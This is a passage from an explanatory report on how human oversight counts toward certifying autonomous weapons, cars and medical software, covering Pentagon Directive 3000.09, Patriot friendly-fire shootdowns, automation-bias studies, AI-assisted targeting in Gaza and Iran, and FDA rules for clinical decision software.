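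The directive sets no maximum failure rate or minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing the creation of those thresholds. Services must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Under the original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), testing was supposed to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected. In the 2023 version, the standard is "sufficient confidence", which more realistically describes what testing can provide.

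Because the testing duties apply to both kinds of weapon, adding an operator lowers the burden of proof less obviously than it does for cars under the UN regulations. But having a person choose the target removes much of what is hardest to verify. If an operator chooses the ship a missile flies to, testers need to show that the missile reliably hits it. If a drone searches for ships itself, they must also show that it recognises enemy vessels and leaves fishing boats alone, in any weather and when the enemy uses decoys.

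### Two approvals and a waiver

Before formal development, a weapon that needs senior review must have the approval of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. It needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group from across the department supports these officials and advises the services on whether a weapon needs review.

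At the development stage, the officials check that the weapon's design will let it keep to the time and area its commander intended, and that its design and planned use account for risks to anyone who is not a target. The service must also have a testing plan, which must be stricter the more harm an unintended attack could do, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

At the fielding stage, the officials verify that the service has tested the weapon in realistic conditions and can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. The service must also have shown that the controls, training and procedures allow people to exercise appropriate judgement.

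Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this final review by senior officials, even though they rely on their operators more than any other kind does. The service must still give operators understandable controls and certify that they have been trained. But the directive does not require anyone to measure how often operators approve a wrong target.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver covers the two approvals and the criteria for them, but not the separate section on testing. The 2012 version of the directive stated that a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 version omits this, but another paragraph still requires the services to legally review every weapon the directive covers.

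Laboratory work and field experiments need no senior approval. But a service cannot avoid the second approval by calling a weapon a prototype, because the directive counts any weapon in operational use as fielded. A previously approved weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially.

### The four exemptions

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

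- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and that select only equipment as targets
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, and that select only equipment as targets
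- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic jamming

A small change to a weapon's design or use can determine whether it is exempt from senior review. The hypothetical weapons below are variations on a missile, a ship's defensive gun and an attack drone.

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Missile fired at a ship that an operator selected | No |
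| The same missile, sent to find any ship of a certain class | Yes |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at its own crewed ship | No |
| The same gun, set to select people on a quay as targets | Yes |
| Drone that searches an area and picks targets to attack | Yes |
| The same drone, with an operator who can stop each attack | Yes |
| The same drone, able to attack only targets that an operator selects | No |
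| The same drone, carrying only a jammer for use against enemy radar | No |

The missile's exemption depends on how narrowly the operator defines the target. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, and let the missile choose among them. A model of tank is too general to count as a group. The missile may also lock on to its target after launch if the crew follow procedures to maximise the chance that only the selected targets are in view when its sensor switches on. The directive sets no minimum for that chance. If another ship sails into view at that moment, the missile could hit it and still count as semi-autonomous.

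The software may identify possible targets, rank them by priority and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to attack. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision, so a weapon can qualify for the exemption from senior review even if the operator accepts the software's recommendation after two seconds.

The ship's gun is exempt although nobody selects each target. The operator must be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon malfunctions. But the exemption is meant for attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, when an operator would also have the least time to notice a mistake. The better justification is that the weapon fires at objects, in defence, when waiting could get the crew killed. Similar reasoning supports Garmin's emergency landing system, because the alternative to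 using it is so bad. The Navy has also used such defences for decades, including the Phalanx gun and the Aegis missile system.

Having a supervisor with a stop button does not exempt the attack drone from the review. Its designer can avoid the review only by letting the operator choose targets and leaving out any autonomous mode, even an optional one. This is stricter than the rule for cars, whose makers can keep highly capable software at Level 2 by telling drivers to supervise it. Commanders must also get the approvals an exempt weapon originally avoided before they modify it or use it outside its exemption.

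### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2012 directive had three exemptions from senior review. The only one for supervised defence covered crewed bases, and crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft that carried the weapon themselves. The 2023 version added uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and also "networked defense", in which the weapon need not be on the base or ship it protects.

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is broader than the one for crewed ships, because it does not require the attack to be sudden or overwhelming. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depends on the word "defending". In enemy territory, almost any weapon on a drone could count as defending it. He imagined a supply-carrying robot dog, armed with an automatic cannon for self-defence, wandering near a tank formation. Tanks usually have people inside, but the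 robot could fire without its maker having obtained senior approval, provided it targeted equipment and not people.

This exemption is the directive's clearest example of giving a weapon certification credit for having a human supervisor. A gun that chooses its own targets to defend an uncrewed boat is exempt from senior review only if an operator can intervene. The operator does not have to select any targets, and the directive does not require a record of how often such operators stop a mistaken attack.

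Breaking Defense interpreted the change for networked defence to mean that a weapon could keep firing after its remote supervisor lost contact with it. That could save lives if an enemy jammed the network before a missile attack, but could kill people if the weapon malfunctioned. The directive does not directly address this situation, but it defines a supervised weapon by its design, so a temporary loss of contact would not obviously change the weapon's category. A regulator of driverless cars would normally expect to know how a loss of contact would be handled before a car went on the road.

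The 2023 version also dropped a 2012 requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles be designed not to start selecting targets themselves if they lost communications. The deletion may matter less than it appears to, since a weapon designed to select its own targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode and so would normally need senior review.

Horowitz described the whole revision as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Outside experts agreed that it made approval easier. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security said that the old directive required a review without explaining how to start one, while the new one provided a flowchart and a working group. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure was meant to encourage project managers to go ahead. Although designers have less reason to avoid the review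 now that the procedure is clearer, the broader exemptions give them more ways to avoid it.

### Has anyone kept an operator to avoid the review?

In March 2019, when the rule was more than six years old, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Horowitz later confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, published before the 2023 revision.

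A total of zero is what one would expect if designers were avoiding the review, but several other explanations fit it equally well:

- The most autonomous projects had not got far enough. In early 2023, the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord uncrewed ships were still experimental.
- The weapons that could already fire automatically, such as the Navy's missile defences, fell under an exemption.
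- The deputy secretary had waived the review for some weapons, so that nobody "required" them to undergo it.
- Services kept an operator because commanders wanted one or because the software could not choose targets well enough.

Showing that organisations avoid the review would take more specific evidence, such as an engineer's account of removing an autonomous mode after learning that it would trigger the review, or a memo weighing the delay against the mode's military value. No official or contractor appears to have described such a case in public, so the claim that organisations choose lower autonomy to escape a burden of proof is plausible for weapons but unproven.

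The Pentagon probably holds records that could help. The directive calls for procurement rules that make each programme document why its weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. A researcher could look for weapons that lost an autonomous mode between the two dates and read the designers' stated reasons. The working group's advice to programmes would also show who asked whether a weapon needed review and what they did after getting an answer.

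The new exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles offers another way to test whether the review discourages such weapons, because it removed a requirement without changing the technology. If the services had been holding these weapons back because of the review, more of them should have appeared after January 2023. But drones were improving quickly in the same years, which could also explain an increase.

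Nobody outside the government can apply either test, because officials stopped answering questions about reviews. Within days of the 2023 revision, they told groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that they could not comment on specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of similar replies, which the department did not explicitly explain. In August 2023 one senior official said that "we have started that process", but that the details were classified. This suggests that at least one programme had by then accepted a review instead of designing its weapon to avoid one.

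The same month, the department launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of inexpensive drones within two years. Deputy secretary Kathleen Hicks said Replicator was "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. Her statement does not specify how many of the drones had an operator choosing targets, or why.

### What Congress now has to be told

Congress has required the Pentagon to disclose more, though to its defence committees and not to the public. The duties come from three successive annual defence laws:

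- The law for fiscal year 2024 requires notice of any change to the directive within 30 days, with an explanation.
- The law for 2025 requires a yearly report through 2029. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that it must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, those that have received a waiver and those under review. The first was due by December 31, 2025.
- The law for 2026 requires notice of every waiver within 30 days. Under the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, but may have a classified annex.

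These reports should allow the committees to tell whether a lack of reviews is due to waivers. The committees are less likely to learn when designers avoid review by keeping a weapon semi-autonomous, because that weapon would not appear on any of the three lists. The Pentagon also does not have to report when a waiver outlasts its expected duration, which Basumallik and colleagues identify as another weakness.

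### The rewrite that was due in September

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy then featured prominently in the Pentagon's contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

On June 5, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also requires rigorous testing and AI that is "controllable", meaning someone can monitor the system and take corrective action. To follow the memorandum, an updated directive could shorten the senior review, require better controls for operators, or do both.

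Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week later. He warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire, and that enemies might provoke accidents to turn allied countries against hosting American forces. He asked how the new directive would prevent this.

The 90 days ended on September 3. By early December, the Pentagon had published no update, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version. Planning for wider use of autonomous weapons has continued. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes preparations for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

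Congress may write some of the rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on June 10. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would make the existing review process a legal requirement. It would also require that operators can supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, which is more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Basumallik and colleagues note that it does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still waive the review.

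The Senate draft largely follows a bill by senior Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their bill, introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026), would require routine testing of prototypes and of deployed weapons throughout their lives. The looser House draft would give the department a year to update its policy and would require procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. Identifying that person would make it easier to assign blame, but would not show that they could have prevented the harm.

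Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill from July that would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, except in missile defence. Because of the word "or", an operator who only watches might be enough. A stronger provision would require commanders, for the first five years, to confirm AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. Such a source is less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes than an operator looking at the AI's display.

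*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and a waiver for commanders. ARI argues that an operator with less time can end up approving attacks without assessing them. Five seconds may still be too short to check a target the operator has never seen, so the figure would need testing with real operators.

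Congress was still working on the final defence bill in early December, and its provisions on autonomous weapons may differ from both drafts.

Any new testing duties would fall heavily on the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 46, about half its previous size. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate draft, meanwhile, would make it responsible for confirming that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies. With fewer testers, the department would have to field these weapons more slowly, accept weaker evidence, or leave more of the decisions to operators.

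The Senate draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they include mistakes that an operator caught in time, which crash reports for Level 2 cars leave out. If the services reported them honestly, the Pentagon could begin to estimate how often the people who supervise its weapons fail to catch a mistake.

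## Do weapon operators exercise real judgement?

The best public evidence on how people supervise a weapon that can fire by itself comes from the Patriot, a US Army air defence system that entered service in 1984. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots with people at the controls shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot fires only if its operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks this mode suited Safeguard far better than the Patriot, which has to tell missiles from aircraft in crowded airspace.

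### One minute to decide

On the night of March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's radar screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

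The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes. The Patriot software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that the Tornado's crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Most of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery.

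If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on false alarms. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

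### A second look that failed

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before launching a missile. This extra human check was in place on April 2, when a Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

According to Hawley, radar interference had created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, the Patriot missile's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

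In Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile, and each report made the others more confident. The centre then ordered the launch. The two accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire, because in the other one an officer did not realise what his order would do.

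### What went wrong before the war

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But the board criticised unreliable identification equipment, poor information sharing between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating designed for heavy missile attacks. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same period, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

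When many friendly aircraft are flying, a worrying share of even a very accurate system's alarms are false. The Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, but these shootdowns were two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%. A crew could correctly believe that the system almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile and still be wrong to trust it when it reported a missile.

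Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that earlier tests had shown the software misclassified aircraft, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor prepared crews for it. The Army's own inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training. According to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had atrophied.

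The two incidents compare as follows on the five conditions for substantive oversight:

| Condition | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About a minute | Probably very little, since crews believed a ballistic missile was coming |
| Information | A missile symbol, no identification signal and poor links to headquarters | A false missile track that other units seemed to confirm |
| Skill | Full training, but little practice with false alarms | By Hawley's account, the officer did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode |
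| Means to intervene | The crew could hold fire | Operators could keep launchers on standby or abort a missile in flight |
| Measured performance | No published miss rate | No published miss rate |

Both crews could have prevented the deaths but had little reason to think they should intervene. The crew in the Tornado case also had far more time to act than the Volvo drivers who hit a garbage bag, so more time alone might not have helped.

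Nobody has published how many false tracks crews rejected, so the 18% figure is not a miss rate. Crews that fired on two false tracks would have a miss rate of 2% if they had rejected 98 others, and 100% if they had rejected none.

The Army later added checks on firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not go as planned. He thought the requirement for "positive human control" could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. He still supported automatic fire against mass missile attacks, which could overwhelm human operators.

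### Experiments on following military advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using features such as tail shape. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested. Horowitz also oversaw the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive.

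Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. These differences are modest, and they measure willingness to follow advice rather than mistakes. Participants had identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to follow the advice.

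In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In easier rounds where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, cadets wrongly followed the AI 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public.

Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people accept its mistakes. The researchers estimated that cadets would follow wrong advice from the AI 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. These figures are closer to a miss rate. If a weapon's safety case assumed that operators catch 99% of bad recommendations, operators who performed like the cadets would miss about eight times as many as assumed.

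The cadets' results suggest that military education may help, but the experiment cannot show that it caused the difference. The cadets already did better in practice rounds, and they took the test three years after the public did. Nobody's life was at stake, and the session typically lasted 12 minutes. The AI's advice was wrong much more often than a mature weapon system's would be, which may have kept people alert. The experiment also did not test whether people notice a danger that the AI fails to mention.

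Cadets and the public both rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds where the AI disagreed with them. Kahn and colleagues point out that rejecting correct advice can also kill people. In their account of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

### Approving targets that software suggests

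The best-known allegations about people approving targets that software recommends concern Lavender, a system Israel has used in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew website Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and officers reportedly checked mainly that the target was male. The report also claimed that the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

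The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, also think the claim that decisions were made in seconds was probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders chose to require.

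Complete review logs could settle how long officers took, but none are public. If the allegation is true, the check would have missed the most likely errors, such as misidentifying a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

### The strikes on Iran

The United States used AI to help select targets on a large scale in its 2026 war with Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. They used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. American officials said Maven identified priority targets and helped choose weapons, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven works with Anthropic's Claude, but The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps find points of interest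 and does not directly create targets.

Officials say humans still approve every target, according to Newser's *Outdated data may be behind US strike on school*. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have spent much longer on each, because many people can work at once and planners may have approved some targets before the war.

Staffing is another reason for concern. Kahn and colleagues note that 20 people using Maven had earlier matched a 2003 targeting team that needed more than 2,000. If both teams handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller team was responsible for 100 times as many. The software may have replaced mostly clerical work, but it could also have left fewer people to notice a mistake.

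On February 28, the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of the dead were children. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October, so what is known about its findings comes from leaks.

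Outdated data is the best-supported cause of the strike on the school. The school was once inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but a wall separated them by 2016, according to satellite analysis cited by Air Force Times. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports a preliminary finding that Central Command used target coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, says investigators blamed a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that did not share information.

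It is unclear whether the AI itself made an error. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, while the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Both could be right, because if a database lists a school as a military building, software can process that record correctly and still recommend the school as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter that relays Bloomberg's reporting, says an internal review cited old imagery, staff cuts and "overreliance" on AI. Overreliance is a fault in how people used the software, and does not show that the software misread anything.

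Human review also failed, though it isn't clear at which step. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor, but reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison of old and new images. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. If so, that person's approval did not protect against a mistake already in the file. Reviewers might have needed a current photograph, rather than more time with the same file, to catch it.

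Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software could compare far more old and new images than analysts have time for. However, it will miss another school wrongly listed as a target if it checks the listing only against the database that supplied it.

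The general claim that AI makes strikes safer for civilians also needs evidence. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no such evidence in the early use of Maven in Somalia, where civilian harm increased after its introduction. Other changes in the campaign, rather than Maven, could explain the increase.

### Judgement before launch

A brief final approval may matter less if people have already made the important decisions carefully. Before a launch, a commander can choose the area, the class of target, the hours of operation and the rules for firing. Suppose a commander lets a Patriot battery fire automatically at ballistic missiles approaching a port for two hours, and closes the airspace to friendly aircraft. Friendly pilots then depend mainly on those decisions for protection, rather than on an operator who has four seconds to stop a shot. The Pentagon's requirement for human judgement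 is broad enough to let people exercise that judgement in these earlier decisions.

The Tornado case supports this argument. The British inquiry thought the software's criteria should have been narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the Patriots were. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Any of these measures might have saved the Tornado without requiring the Patriot crew to make a better decision in the one minute they had.

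But early decisions can be careless too, and good ones can go out of date. The compound in Minab was presumably a military site when someone first listed it. The person who gives final approval may be the only one able to notice what has changed since, and needs current information to do so. If commanders knowingly accepted a 10% error rate from Lavender, they did exercise judgement before the strikes, but that does not make their decision lawful or right.

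To show that earlier judgement was substantive, a military would need evidence such as:

- A record from before the launch that states the permitted area, targets and times, the expected risk to civilians and friendly forces, and the reasons for accepting it
- The date on which someone last checked each fixed target against current information
- Test results for the weapon in similar conditions, with proof that the commander saw the error rates before setting the rules
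- Conditions that cancel the authorisation, such as a friendly aircraft entering the area, and a person or system that watches for them
- Cases in which commanders rejected a plan or narrowed it because of the risk

Rules set in advance are easier to test than decisions an operator makes in seconds. The Army could test a Patriot's proposed settings on recorded radar tracks from 41,000 friendly sorties. If the system never tried to fire, the rule of three would put the error rate below about one in 14,000 sorties, provided the recordings resembled the next war. The system could still shoot down up to three friendly aircraft in a war of the same size, so planners would also need safe corridors or other protection.

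In an exercise, an examiner could test planners by adding schools, hospitals and outdated coordinates to a realistic target list, without telling them which entries were wrong, and counting how many they removed. If the planners removed all 300 planted errors, their miss rate on errors of that kind would probably be below 1%.

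## Is certification the cause, or do liability, cost and capability explain more?

Companies and armed forces may keep a human supervisor for reasons that have little to do with certification. The machine may still need help, or the supervisor may be there to take the blame when something goes wrong. Full autonomy may cost more than buyers will pay, or workers and the public may insist on a human supervisor however capable the machine is.

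### What each explanation predicts

These explanations make different predictions about what would happen if certification became easier and nothing else changed.

| Main reason for keeping a person | If certification became easier | What else would remove the person |
|---|---|---|
| Certification: nobody can prove the machine safe alone | Makers would soon remove the person | Better methods of proof |
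| Capability: the machine needs help | Little would change | A better machine |
| Liability: the person takes the blame | Little would change | Laws or insurance that limit what the maker pays |
| Cost: autonomy is too expensive | Little would change, unless certification was a large part of the cost | Cheaper equipment, or supervisors who cost more |
| Demand: people want a human there | Little would change | A shift in opinion or a new labour agreement |

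Capability and certification are easy to confuse because a poor machine is also hard to certify. A capability problem is a weakness the maker knows about, like the one Tesla described when it told California that its software might not respond to emergency vehicles. A certification gap can remain after engineers have fixed every weakness they know of, because they still cannot show that the unknown ones are rare enough.

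Keeping a human driver is cheaper in private cars but not in taxis. A Tesla owner supervises the car for free, whereas a company that runs a taxi 16 hours a day and pays its drivers $20 an hour spends about $117,000 a year on wages for that taxi. If cost explains deployment, taxis should lose their drivers first, as they have. But taxis are also easier to certify, because a company can confine them to streets it has mapped.

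In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills that would have required a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. The Teamsters union strongly supported the bills, but the governor vetoed both.

### Advice that a doctor can check

Medicine offers a cleaner comparison, because US law exempts some software from regulation if a clinician can check its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, and often reviews evidence about it before sale. Congress created the exemption in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

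- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or published guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

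A program that suggests treatments for kidney failure can meet these conditions if it shows the doctor which guidelines it applied and how the patient matches them. If it gave the same advice directly to patients, it would count as a device. The program would make the same errors either way, so the lighter regulatory burden comes entirely from the clinician's presence.

This certification credit is unusually large because it removes all of the FDA's device requirements. The agency recommends that makers explain the software's method, data and clinical results in plain language, and some makers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation. But the FDA does not ask them to measure how often clinicians reject wrong advice.

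When deciding whether to exempt software from regulation, the FDA considers whether clinicians have enough time to review its reasoning. Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify, because clinicians are unlikely to have that time and the agency expects automation bias to increase under time pressure. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble may avoid regulation, but one that predicts it for the next 24 hours does not. By contrast, the rules for Level 2 cars count human supervision in the system's favor, even though the supervisor may have only seconds to act.

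In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance that relaxed one of the limits on exempt software. Such software could previously offer only a list of options, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA now says it will not enforce its device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the FDA's overall approach as unchanged.

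This change is a good test of the certification explanation. Under the old rule, a maker whose program had found the one suitable antibiotic still had a reason to show doctors a list. If makers now drop the list without changing the underlying software, the old rule was probably why they showed it. Nobody appears to have published that comparison yet.

### An eye test without an eye specialist

The exemption was never available to IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Because it analyses photographs, it would have counted as a device even if a specialist had checked every result. In April 2018, the FDA authorised it to work without a specialist, the first such authorisation for a diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist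 or another screening in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The developers froze the software before the trial, and the sites' existing staff operated it after about four hours of training. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin assessed the same patients' eyes from retinal scans and wider photographs.

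The researchers could fully analyse 819 patients. The system caught 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity, the share of those patients it detected, was 87.2%, against a target of 85%. Its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly cleared, was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. The true sensitivity could plausibly be between 82% and 91%, so it may be slightly below the target. According to MobiHealthNews' *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy*, the lead author founded the company that makes IDx-DR. However, the reading centre decided which patients had the disease.

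Direct proof was possible because the task was narrow. The software answers one question about four photographs, and experts can establish the right answer. The disease was also common among the participants, partly because the researchers recruited extra patients who were more likely to have it.

The FDA could also accept a system that missed 13% of cases, though an autopilot that missed 13% of dangerous failures would be intolerable. A patient whose disease the system misses has another chance at the next screening, and in earlier studies ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had caught only 33% to 73% of cases. If the FDA had demanded no more than one miss in 10,000, then by the rule of three the trial would have needed about 30,000 patients with the disease and no misses. At the trial's rate of disease, that would have meant enrolling about 125,000 people.

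A system built for a narrow task can miss signs of other diseases. Eleven patients in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system did not refer six of them. A specialist looking for retinopathy might have noticed the enlargement. The trial also showed the value of testing in real clinics, because an almost identical system had caught 97% of retinopathy cases in a laboratory dataset.

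IDx had a strong commercial reason to remove the specialist, since fewer than half of people with diabetes get the eye examinations they should. The company also accepted liability for the system's errors. Once it had a target that it could test on 900 patients, it met the target and removed the specialist. Innolitics (2022) summarises a later 531-patient trial of a competing system from AEYE Health. The IDx case fits what the certification explanation predicts when a company can afford to prove that its system works. However, a task narrow enough to certify is also easier to automate well, so the case does not separate the effect of certification from that of capability.

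### The human who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains how a supervisor with little control over an automated system can protect its reputation by taking the blame when it fails. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the wings stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the readings and silenced the stall warning. Whenever the pilots began to lower the nose, which was the right response, the warning came back. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

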